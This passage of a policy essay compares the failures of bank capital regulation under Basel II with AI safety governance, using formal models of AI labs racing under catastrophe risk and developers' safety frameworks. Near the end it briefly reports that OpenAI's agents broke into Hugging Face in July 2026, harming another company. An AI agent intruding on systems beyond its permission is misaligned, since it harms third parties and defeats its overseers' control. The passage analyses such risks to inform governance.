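K is the capital needed per euro lent. PD is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan the bank loses if that happens. N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell) curve, G is its inverse, and m adjusts for the length of the loan. R measures how closely borrowers' finances move together with the economy. It plays a similar role to the default correlation in the two-loan example, but it describes borrowers' finances, not their defaults.

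Suppose a bank has a €1 million loan, with two and a half years to run, to a company that no agency has rated. Under the simpler version of the model approach, the bank estimates the probability of default (PD) and supervisors set everything else.

1. The bank estimates PD at 1 percent from its records of similar borrowers. Basel II required at least five years of data.
2. The supervisors' formula gives R a value of 0.19 for a company with this PD.
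3. The formula then works out the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. For this loan it is 14 percent.
4. The supervisors set LGD at 45 percent, so the loss in that terrible year is 6.3 percent of the loan.
5. The bank should already have covered the loss it expects in an average year, which is 1 percent times 45 percent, or 0.45 percent. Subtracting this leaves just under 5.9 percent.
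6. The adjustment for the loan's length multiplies the result by 1.26. K is therefore 7.4 percent, and the bank needs about €73,900 of capital.

The table shows the same loan with other estimates. It leaves out the 6 percent surcharge that Basel II added to all these results.

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Capital under the model formula | Capital under the standard calculation |
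|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | €11,600 | €80,000 |
| 0.5% | €55,700 | €80,000 |
| 1% | €73,900 | €80,000 |
| 1.5% | €84,500 | €80,000 |
| 5% | €119,900 | €80,000 |

A bank that reports a 0.5 percent chance of default on its loans when the true figure is 1 percent cuts the capital it must hold against them by about a quarter, so the same capital can support a third more lending. The error can't be detected from a single loan, because a borrower with a 1 percent chance of default will almost certainly pay in any given year. The Basel Committee knew that banks' estimates would contain mistakes, and it based capital requirements on losses in a one-in-a-thousand year partly to leave room for them.

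A lender that applied for approval in 2006 could meet the five-year minimum with data from years in which house prices had only risen. The formula also calculates capital for each loan separately, so a bank that has lent to every builder in one town needs no more capital for its next loan to a builder than a bank with borrowers across the continent. Supervisors could require more capital from the first bank, but they had to decide to do it.

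### The objection of 2001

Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues had raised most of the main problems in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), while the Basel Committee was still consulting. Five of the seven contributors worked at the London School of Economics' Financial Markets Group, including Charles Goodhart, a former Bank of England policymaker.

Their main argument was that risk is endogenous, meaning that it depends on how people respond to it, whereas the weather does not depend on the forecast. If many banks use similar models, a fall in prices raises all their risk estimates at once. The banks then sell together to get back within their limits, and prices fall further. A model fitted to calm years cannot capture this, because banks were not rushing to sell then. *An Academic Response to Basel II* also argued that the standard statistical models underestimate the chance of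 several assets losing value together, that rating agencies were an unreliable basis for the standard calculation, and that the new rules would make lending booms and busts more extreme.

Ward's *The Supervisory Approach* (2002) criticised the same change from another angle. Conventional wisdom had moved away from fixed rules and towards supervisors who rely on a bank's own estimates and check its systems and controls. Ward acknowledged that there were good reasons for this, since the financial world is too complex for simple rules and rules become obsolete as it changes. But he found four problems with the new approach.

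These critics published well before the crisis. The Committee changed much of its 2001 draft before issuing the final text, but it kept the banks' own estimates at the centre.

### German banks' estimates against actual defaults

Testing whether banks used their risk models honestly requires the banks' estimates and data on how the same loans later performed. Germany's central bank had both, and *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used its loan records to study what happened after Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Banks could choose between their own models and a standard approach with a fixed rule. Those that chose models switched gradually, because the supervisor had to certify each model for one part of the loan book at a time. For several years, a single bank therefore had some company loans under its own model and others under the standard approach,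 so the study could compare loans from the same bank at the same time.

In an earlier version, which the European Central Bank published in 2016, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were too low by between 0.5 and 1 percentage point. In the example above, the bank would estimate a borrower's true 1.5 percent chance of default at between 0.5 and 1 percent, and would hold between €55,700 and €73,900 of capital against the loan when it should hold €84,500. Loans under the model approach also defaulted more often and lost more than loans under the standard approach, although the banks held much less capital against them.

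Defaults often exceed forecasts in a recession, and the German data cover one, so even honest models would look inaccurate. But honest error should not depend on how much a bank stands to gain, and the published study found that underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it. The earlier version adds that banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the model approach. It seems that somebody at the banks knew these loans were riskier than the figures sent to the supervisor showed, and charged for it. This is stronger evidence of knowing conduct than there is for American mortgage managers, since those managers bought houses at the top of the market.

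The interest rates may have a more innocent explanation. A supervisor will only approve a model whose inputs it can check, but a loan officer may charge more because of a bad impression of the borrower that the model leaves out. The bank would then have charged for a risk it had not reported, without anyone intending to deceive. Capital would still have been too low, and the banks had little reason to improve the model.

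Large banks could afford to build risk models and get them approved. They benefited from lower capital requirements and expanded at the expense of smaller banks, so the arrangement rewarded the firms whose failure would do the most harm.

The study covers loans to German companies, so it offers no direct evidence about American mortgages. When the crisis began, American banks were still using the 1988 rule for ordinary loans, so approved default models cannot explain Washington Mutual's collapse. Internal models did matter in the United States for securities that banks intended to trade. Since 1998, large banks had set capital for these by estimating how much they could lose over a short period, mostly from recent prices. Prices of top-rated CDO tranches had barely moved, so the estimated losses were small. The fixed rules also had a flaw, because regulators had tied them to the rating agencies'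 ratings. From 2001, American banks needed only $1.60 of capital for each $100 of AAA mortgage securities, against $4 for ordinary home loans.

The comparison with AI therefore holds in a narrower form. Fixed rules gave no protection when they relied on someone else's judgment of the risk, and banks that measured their own risk underreported it. Governments that read AI developers' capability evaluations are in a weaker position than the German central bank in one respect. The central bank could check banks' estimates against the outcomes of thousands of loans, but governments have few recorded disasters against which to check an estimate of catastrophic misuse.

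### A stress test that stood still

A regulator can build its own risk model instead of relying on measurements from the firms it supervises. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), the American agency that supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, did this. Congress had told it to calculate how much capital the two companies would need to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large interest-rate changes, and its test took effect in 2002.

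Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the main American home loan. They call the test a spectacular failure for two reasons. OFHEO never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, even though lending changed enormously, and the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Each fault on its own led OFHEO to underestimate losses substantially.

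In July 2008 OFHEO's director said publicly that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had adequate capital. About two months later the government took them over, and it eventually put in roughly $190 billion. OFHEO had written its capital test into a published regulation, so updating it would have required formal public consultation, and the two companies, which had great influence in Congress, would have contested the change. Congress had also fixed their minimum capital by law, at 2.5 percent of assets and 0.45 percent of the mortgages they guaranteed, so OFHEO could not simply raise those numbers.

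Frame and colleagues thus distinguish a measurement's quality from its independence. OFHEO produced its own numbers, but they were wrong because nobody updated them. An evaluation for AI systems would become outdated much faster than a mortgage model, since new systems arrive every few months.

### Bear Stearns and Northern Rock

The SEC regulated the investment banks' securities-trading subsidiaries but had no legal authority over the parent companies. European law was about to require an official body to supervise each group as a whole, and in 2004 the SEC offered to let parent companies that volunteered for its supervision use their own models to calculate how much capital their main trading subsidiaries needed. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns all joined.

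The SEC's inspector general concluded in September 2008 that Bear Stearns was meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. The SEC also received Lehman's incomplete stress tests, and Valukas told Congress that the SEC had known Lehman was above its own risk limits and had accepted this. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme in September 2008 and said that voluntary regulation does not work.

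The 2004 bargain gave supervisors figures that looked like a check on the investment banks but were mostly the banks' own work. This was a more serious fault than the one critics sometimes allege. They blame the bargain for the banks' enormous borrowing, claiming that it released them from a limit of $12 of debt for each dollar of capital. That limit had not applied to these banks for decades, and several had borrowed about as heavily in the late 1990s.

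The FSA approved Northern Rock's risk models at the end of June 2007. Under those models, the risk weight of a typical home loan fell from 50 percent to about 15 percent, which reduced the minimum capital for a £100,000 mortgage from £4,000 to £1,200. In July the bank announced that it had capital to spare and raised its interim dividend by about 30 percent, and in mid-September its depositors began a run.

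Northern Rock failed because of how it was funded, not because of its risk model. It had paid for long mortgages largely by borrowing from professional investors for short periods, and in August 2007 they stopped lending. The credit risk formula does not cover this danger, and Basel II set no international minimum for the cash a bank must keep at hand. Approving the model still did harm, because it let the bank prepare a payout to shareholders weeks before it needed all its money. The approval also shows how a supervisor can spend a great deal of effort checking one risk while another grows.

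### The case for models, and a floor under them

Supervisors still have reasons to let banks use their own models. A fixed rule also distorts what banks do. If a very safe loan and a risky one need the same €80,000 of capital, the risky loan earns more on that capital, so the bank has a reason to sell the safe loan and keep the risky one. Banks did this on a large scale under the 1988 rule, partly by securitising good loans. A bank that must measure its risks to satisfy a supervisor may also learn something about them, as the better firms had in 2007.

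Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight, and a bank needs capital of at least 8 percent of the total. The 7.4 percent requirement in the worked example therefore corresponds to a risk weight of 92 percent. In December 2017 the Basel Committee settled on a compromise called the output floor, which lets a bank use its own models but keeps its total of weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard calculation would give. If the standard calculation gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

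Basel II also began with a floor, but unlike the permanent 2017 floor, it was meant to ease banks into the new system. The Basel II text, published by the Bank for International Settlements, set it at 95 percent of the 1988 calculation for the year from the end of 2006, 90 percent for the next year and 80 percent for the year after that.

A floor limits the total damage from bad estimates, whether they come from dishonesty, short records or simple error, and a supervisor doesn't have to work out which model is wrong. But if a bank's models give €80 billion when the right answer is €95 billion, a floor below €80 billion has no effect. The floor also applies to the bank as a whole, so an estimate that is much too low in one business can be offset by a cautious one elsewhere. And a bank already at the floor can't lower its capital requirement by replacing a risky loan with a safer one of the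 same standard weight, which brings back some of the problem that models were supposed to solve.

### Where the floor stands in late 2026

Almost nine years after the agreement, no two of the three main jurisdictions are doing the same thing.

The United States intends to do without the output floor and remove most of the models. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* describes a March 2026 proposal under which the largest banks would use standard calculations instead of internal models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from things like fraud and lawsuits. They could still use models for market risk, the risk of losses on assets they trade, with no output floor. For lending, this goes further than Basel requires, and a floor has little purpose without models. The missing floor matters more for trading, where banks could keep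 their models. The positions that did the most damage at UBS in 2007 were ones it had measured as trading assets. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote before the end of the month.

The European Union has put the floor into law and is now reconsidering it. The floor began at 50 percent in 2025, rose to 55 percent in 2026 and should reach 72.5 percent in 2030, though some temporary reliefs last until the end of 2032. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that risk charges would rise by 8 percent on average once the full floor applies in 2033. European banks object that most companies on the continent have no credit rating. The standard calculation gives these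 companies a weight of 100 percent however safe they are, while the formula would give one with a 0.1 percent chance of default a weight of about 30 percent. Lending to such a company therefore pushes a bank towards the floor.

In July 2026 the European Commission promised "clear proposals" to reform the output floor. Its financial services commissioner, Maria Luis Albuquerque, played down the idea of abolishing it and hinted at more temporary relief, according to The Business Times' *Europe seeking 'balance' in review of capital rule ditched by US*. The European Central Bank's supervisors support the floor. Draft legislation should follow in the first quarter of 2027, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Unveils Reform Agenda For EU Bank Competitiveness*, and negotiations will take much longer. National supervisors are already divided. Wilkes (2026) reports resistance from Finland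 and the Netherlands in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*. Walker (2026) estimates in *Rewriting the output floor* that, of the options under discussion, making the temporary reliefs permanent would cut capital requirements the most by 2033.

The United Kingdom has delayed its version, known as Basel 3.1, to 1 January 2027. The floor will start at 60 percent and reach 72.5 percent in 2030. *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* (Mok, 2026) shows that the effects will differ a good deal, with Lloyds expecting to gain and Barclays facing higher weighted assets. The Bank of England is also cutting other requirements. In November it announced plans to lower them by 0.6 percentage points for the largest UK-focused lenders, after banks complained that overlapping rules counted the same risks more than once. Together, the Bank's planned changes would add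 about £175 billion of lending capacity, according to The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*.

Each government can cite the others' lapses as a reason to weaken its own rules. When asked whether weakening the floor would damage Europe's standing, Albuquerque answered that it was not as if everybody else was faithfully implementing Basel. Regulators also have a reason not to be the strictest, because large international banks can move some of their business to other countries, much as Countrywide could change its regulator by applying for a different charter. Several countries agreed on the standard because they had all suffered the same crisis, and it has become harder to keep as the crisis recedes.

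### What reform could and could not repair

The easiest problem for legislators to fix was regulators' lack of legal powers. In 2010 the US Congress gave regulators authority over most private derivatives and made a new consumer agency responsible for the mortgage rules that the Federal Reserve had neglected. Improving risk measurement was harder, but supervisors made progress. The Federal Reserve now stress-tests large banks every year with its own models and revises the scenario each time, which avoids both of OFHEO's mistakes as long as the Fed keeps doing it.

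Supervisors' failure to use their powers has been harder to fix. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The supervisors had examiners inside the bank, clear legal authority and fifteen years of books about the 2008 crisis to draw on.

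## Formal models of racing under a shared danger

Supervision matters only if firms left to themselves would take too much risk. Economists study when that happens by building formal models, in which they specify what each firm can gain or lose and work out what it will choose. Even a very simple model can explain why firms that understand a danger may keep adding to it.

### Three firms and one disaster

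Suppose three firms develop the same technology. Any of them can speed up and take business worth 10 from its rivals, 5 from each. Speeding up also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost every firm 300. This adds 6 to the firm's own expected losses, so it expects to be 4 better off by speeding up. The calculation is the same whatever the others do, so all three speed up. Each then gains 10 from its rivals and loses 10 to them. The chance of disaster has risen by 6 points, so each firm has an expected loss of 18.

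A firm that held back alone would do even worse, losing 10 to its rivals and another 12 from the 4 points of risk they create. Yet each of the three would be 18 better off under a rule that kept everyone slow. The rule would have to be binding, because a firm that could quietly break it would gain 4.

The race has two causes. Each firm gains by taking from its rivals, and each ignores the expected harm of 12 that its speed does to the other two. Removing either cause would stop the race. If a firm had nothing to take from its rivals, speeding up would bring it an expected loss of 6 and no gain. If it had to pay for all the harm it did, its expected loss would be 18, against a gain of 10. A great enough danger would also stop the race. If speeding up added 4 points of risk, each firm's own expected loss would be 12, which is more than its gain, so it would stay slow out of self-interest.

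### Unknown borrowers and embarrassed managers

Models of bank lending explain the race differently, because bankers before 2008 did not see a bad loan as a step towards one disaster that would hit every bank. In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's *Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (2006), a bank learns about its own customers by lending to them, and its rivals don't see what it has learned. When a stranger applies, the bank can't tell whether the applicant is new to borrowing or has been refused by another bank. It can protect itself by demanding collateral, which is property it may seize if the borrower fails to pay. Bad borrowers are less willing to pledge collateral.

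In an invented example, 20 bad borrowers whom other banks have refused are looking for loans, and one in ten new borrowers is also bad. If there are 20 new borrowers, 22 of the 40 applicants are bad, and a bank that lends without collateral will lose heavily. If a boom brings in 180 new borrowers, only 38 of the 200 applicants are bad. A bank can now afford to stop requiring collateral, and a bank that still requires it will lose good new customers to rivals that don't. The banks end up with worse loans even though the average applicant has improved, because they now lend to all 38 bad borrowers.

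Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that when banks loosen their lending standards, lending grows and bank profits fall. A financial crisis becomes more likely, but banks and borrowers together may still be better off, whereas in the three-firm example the loosening is pure waste. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez offered the model to explain why lending booms and then banking crises had followed the lifting of financial controls in many emerging economies. The American mortgage refusals that Dell'Ariccia later studied with Igan and Laeven fit the same pattern.

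Caution can also spread between lenders. In a draft model by Fishman, Parker and Straub (2019), a lender that screens strictly leaves more bad borrowers for all lenders to face later, which gives the others more reason to screen. A temporary downturn can therefore leave credit tight for a long time.

In *Reputation, risk-taking, and macroprudential policy*, Aikman, Nelson and Tanaka (2015) attribute reckless lending to managers' fear of looking incompetent. Investors can't observe a manager's ability, so they judge it by the profits the bank announces. Low profits reveal little about the manager when the whole economy is weak, but in a boom they suggest incompetence. A manager whose bank is struggling in a boom may therefore hide a poor result and make a risky bet in the hope of catching up.

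The three economists set out a simple version in an earlier draft, *Credit, Capital and Crises* (2011). Suppose a successful bank earns 10 in each of two periods, and a struggling bank earns only 4 in the first. The struggling bank can admit this and stop, or it can claim to have earned 10, raise new money at a cost of 1, and gamble. The gamble has a one-in-five chance of bringing its total to 20, the same as the successful bank's, and otherwise the bank loses everything. The average result is 4, which the bank already had, so gambling loses 1 on average after the cost of the new money. But if the gamble succeeds, nobody finds out about the bad first period. If exposure would do the manager damage worth more than 5, a one-in-five chance of avoiding it is worth more than 1, and the manager gambles.

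Higher capital requirements raise the cost of new money, because equity is more expensive than debt. If doubling the requirement raises that cost from 1 to 2, the manager gambles only if the damage from exposure would be more than 10. Aikman and colleagues conclude that regulators should raise requirements for all banks in moderately good times. In very good times only a few banks are struggling, and a requirement high enough to stop them from gambling would burden all the sound ones. They also find that when conditions are worsening quickly, announcing this publicly can do a lot to discourage gambling.

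In this model, a manager is more tempted to hide bad results when other managers do, because admitting one then looks worse. Each of the three firms in the earlier example, by contrast, speeds up whatever the others do. The model is close to Charles Prince's remark about having to dance while the music played. Aikman and colleagues treat reputation as a stand-in for several pressures, including pay and promotion based on relative performance and governments' greater willingness to rescue banks that fail together.

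As evidence, the 2011 draft reports that big British banks' share returns were most alike in the boom years of 2004 to 2007, as they might be if weak banks were imitating strong ones. But a boom that lifted every bank would have produced the same pattern.

### The speed of three racing laboratories

The early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In it, several teams each decide once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first, and a large enough prize leads them to skimp on precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race of this kind between three laboratories.

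Gan's race covers what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. A catastrophe at any lab (a disastrous failure or a loss of control over an AI system) wipes out what all the labs own. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Going slowly helps because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives.

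| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, each counting all the harm it does | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
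| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37-month figure is not in the paper but follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The common rule is the single research share that would maximize the three labs' combined profits. Gan does not count the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone outside the labs, so the rule may not be the one a government should choose.

Cutting research's share of a lab's computing power from half to almost nothing makes the period only about four times as long, because Gan assumes that the labs' computing power doubles every six months, so a slow lab has far more machines when it reaches each stage.

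To find how fast the labs go, Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay must make the industry before a lab accepts it. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risks. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year comes to 12 percent, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least r, the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. A racing lab demands a cut of at least

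N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, κ (kappa) measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own. Gan uses three labs, an r of 0.25 percent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half. The first term is 0.75 percent, three times the cost of waiting, because a lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. The second term, the pull of the prize, is 7.5 percent. Together they make about 8.3 percent, 33 times what the labs would demand under the common rule.

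The share of the danger that comes from rivalry, rather than from harm that each lab ignores, depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize for speed while labs still ignore the harm they do to others lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first counts all the harm, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 percent of the gap to rivalry. The three-firm example is an extreme case, since removing either cause ended the race completely and neither had a fixed share. The causes multiply each other because a lab that counts a third of the harm behaves as though every private gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

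One lab slowing alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. Suppose one of three labs cuts its research share to the rule's 0.06 percent. Its two rivals cut their shares only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement if all three followed the rule. By Gan's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1 percent, which few boards would accept in exchange for moderately lower risk.

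More safety spending doesn't solve the problem either. When Gan makes every lab in his model spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent when the labs also follow a common rule on speed. He therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to a limit on speed.

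In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two racing labs to 81 percent with four or five. If every lab immediately published what it learned about capability, nobody could get ahead, and in theory all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would read whatever came out. The model covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, so it also leaves out people who would use the published findings to do harm.

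### What Gan assumed and what he calculated

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent for his model from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the figure he used to set how quickly safety research produces results. He assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and chose κ to match. His calculation therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward an early arrival if labs raced this hard, and what a common rule would change, but not whether they do. Gan calls the numbers a scenario, not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk.

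The results are fairly sensitive to the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and rivalry accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average instead of 65. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes labs spend exactly half of their computing power on research, because they would go faster even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, below that threshold. He argues that the chance should be higher in a model that assumes a full-speed race than in a general estimate. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how much higher it should be.

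The result also depends on delay making AI safer, which people who oppose slowing AI development often doubt. If safety researchers learned nothing from extra time, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, and in Gan's model even the common rule would not slow the labs. Gan bases the pace of learning on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of outside risk assessments and a government cap would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. His own assumption is that a twelve-month pause would have the same effect.

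### When two firms can pace themselves

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a speed once and keeps to it, so no lab can reward or punish another's later behavior. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety, which stands for alignment research or institutional readiness, improves at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety allows. It can then happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

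Fudenberg and Koh compare the hazard of racing with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here α is how quickly a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β is how quickly they shrink with its rival's capability, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Pacing is not, if the firms start level and just within the limit of safety.
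- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

At the lower cutoff, two firms do equally well whether both race or both slow down. When both race, each firm's profit growth rises by α from its own progress and falls by β from its rival's, so the net gain is small. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm whose rival will race anyway loses the full α by slowing down and still loses β. Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer that both slow down, but neither can bring that about alone.

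In one example, a leading firm can slow to the pace of safety, let its rival catch up and then resume racing. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough for the firm to keep racing. If the rival would respond by slowing down too, the same pause would lead to lasting safety and higher profits for both.

In this model, low hazard means low compared with the growth of profits. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, so a disaster that killed many people would count for no more than one that just closed both companies. They note that companies that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily. If the danger to the public is serious but the expected loss to the companies is modest, the companies will race by choice. A rule that slowed them would cost them money, so regulators should expect them to resist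 it. In the middle range of hazard, companies might welcome help in reaching an agreement, which they would then have their own reasons to keep.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing more attractive, because a firm gives up less by staying within the limit. If the hazard is a constant 0.45 whenever a firm goes past that limit, and safety moves at half of top speed, only racing is stable. If safety moved at 0.8 of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and firms would pace. But cooperation has to start early. If capability is already far ahead of safety, even firms following a pacing strategy keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to disaster in the meantime.

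### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

The pacing agreement depends on each firm noticing when the other breaks it. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress stays private until it deploys the new system some time later. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead that its rival discovers only at deployment. The rival can then punish it by racing, but by then it is too late to take the lead back.

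When the hazard is too low for pacing, secrecy makes no difference, and when it is above the upper cutoff, the firms pace however long the lag is. In the middle range, they can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough, and the paper gives an equation for the longest lag that allows it. With α, β and g as before, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, that lag is about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6 it is about 0.09, roughly a seventh as long. These units don't convert to months, but the comparison suggests that firms near the lower cutoff need to see each other's work almost immediately to keep pacing.

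Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the danger grew when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. In their model, teams decide only once, so news of a close rival can push a team to cut safety but can't help anyone hold a rival to a promise. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether companies will have time to see and respond to each other's moves. They might not if the decisive stretch of AI development lasted only a few weeks.

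### What carries over from lending to AI

In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, lending standards fall because banks can't distinguish new borrowers from those that rivals have refused. This mechanism has no real counterpart in AI. The nearest equivalent is a user who tries a second developer after being turned away by the first. That user might do harm but doesn't leave the second developer with a bad debt, and a developer has no reason to relax its tests just because most of its new users are honest. Anyone who argues from loan standards to AI safety standards is relying on a general idea about competition, since the model's mechanism is specific to lending.

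The fear of looking bad carries over to AI more easily. Investors and customers constantly compare AI companies, and the head of one that has fallen behind may prefer a risky release to admitting that its systems are worse. UBS reasoned similarly when it tried to catch up with its competitors in subprime securities. An AI company would find it harder to pretend that its systems are good, because outsiders can test a released system within days, whereas a bank could hide a poor loan book for years. But the company could still hide what it had skipped to release the system.

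The models also differ over who bears the harm when things go wrong. Aikman and colleagues assume that a bank bears all its own losses, but many real lenders sold their loans to investors, and the hope of a government rescue could make the remaining risk seem smaller. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model assume a disaster that nobody in the industry survives. An AI company that believes this has a stronger reason to hold back than a bank that expected to sell its loans before prices fell, which is why a high enough hazard produces pacing in these models without any regulator.

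The assumption that the racing firms bear the harm themselves fits a loss of control over an advanced system better than it fits most accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, another company suffered the damage. If each firm in the three-firm example bore only 30 of the 900 in total harm and outsiders bore the rest, a firm's own expected loss from speeding up would fall from 6 to 0.6. Its gain of 10 would far exceed that loss, and would still exceed it if the danger were ten times as great.

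The two recent models of AI racing differ on which firms create the danger. Gan gives each lab its own share of the hazard, so a lab that slows down always removes some of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm creates the danger. The leader can make everyone safe by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up, and a follower that slows down achieves nothing directly. A company in third place that paused could therefore reduce the risk under Gan's assumptions but would have almost no effect under Fudenberg and Koh's. Which model is more accurate depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the most capable system or also from the many slightly weaker ones.

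In all these models of AI racing, firms know how dangerous racing is. Loan and housing records suggest that most bankers did not. The same tools can describe firms that misjudge the danger. For example, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, two firms facing a hazard of 1.2 would pace if they knew the hazard, but would race if both believed it was 0.4.

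## What AI developers promised and did

Unlike the firms in these models, which only speed up or slow down, real AI developers have made promises. Since 2023, several have published safety frameworks that describe when they would hold a system back. Outsiders can compare these rules with later revisions and with what the companies did once a rule became burdensome. Anthropic has loosened a rule and named competitors as a reason, and OpenAI has reserved the right to do the same. Both have also paused work on their most advanced systems.

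### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, the company could release a system only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced that ceiling with two capability levels (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A system at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A system at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs the safeguards while it is still building the system. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide.

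In the same update, OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its rules if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, writing that "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that critics objected to the clause.

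The conditions would make it hard for OpenAI to use the clause quietly, but they still let the least careful company lower the standards of the others. Suppose a careless rival's release raises the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack from 1 percent to 3 percent, and OpenAI calculates that matching it would add only another 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI could fairly call that a small increase, but if four other companies did the same, the five together would add a full percentage point without any one of them looking reckless. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also easy to meet when the rival is careless.

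Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023.

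Lehman Brothers also revised its limit just as it reached it, in its case by raising it. The parallel with OpenAI is loose so far, because OpenAI itself announced the rewrite and paired it with stricter monitoring and earlier safeguards. The parallel would become close if the new version let OpenAI build Critical systems with weaker protection than the old one required.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

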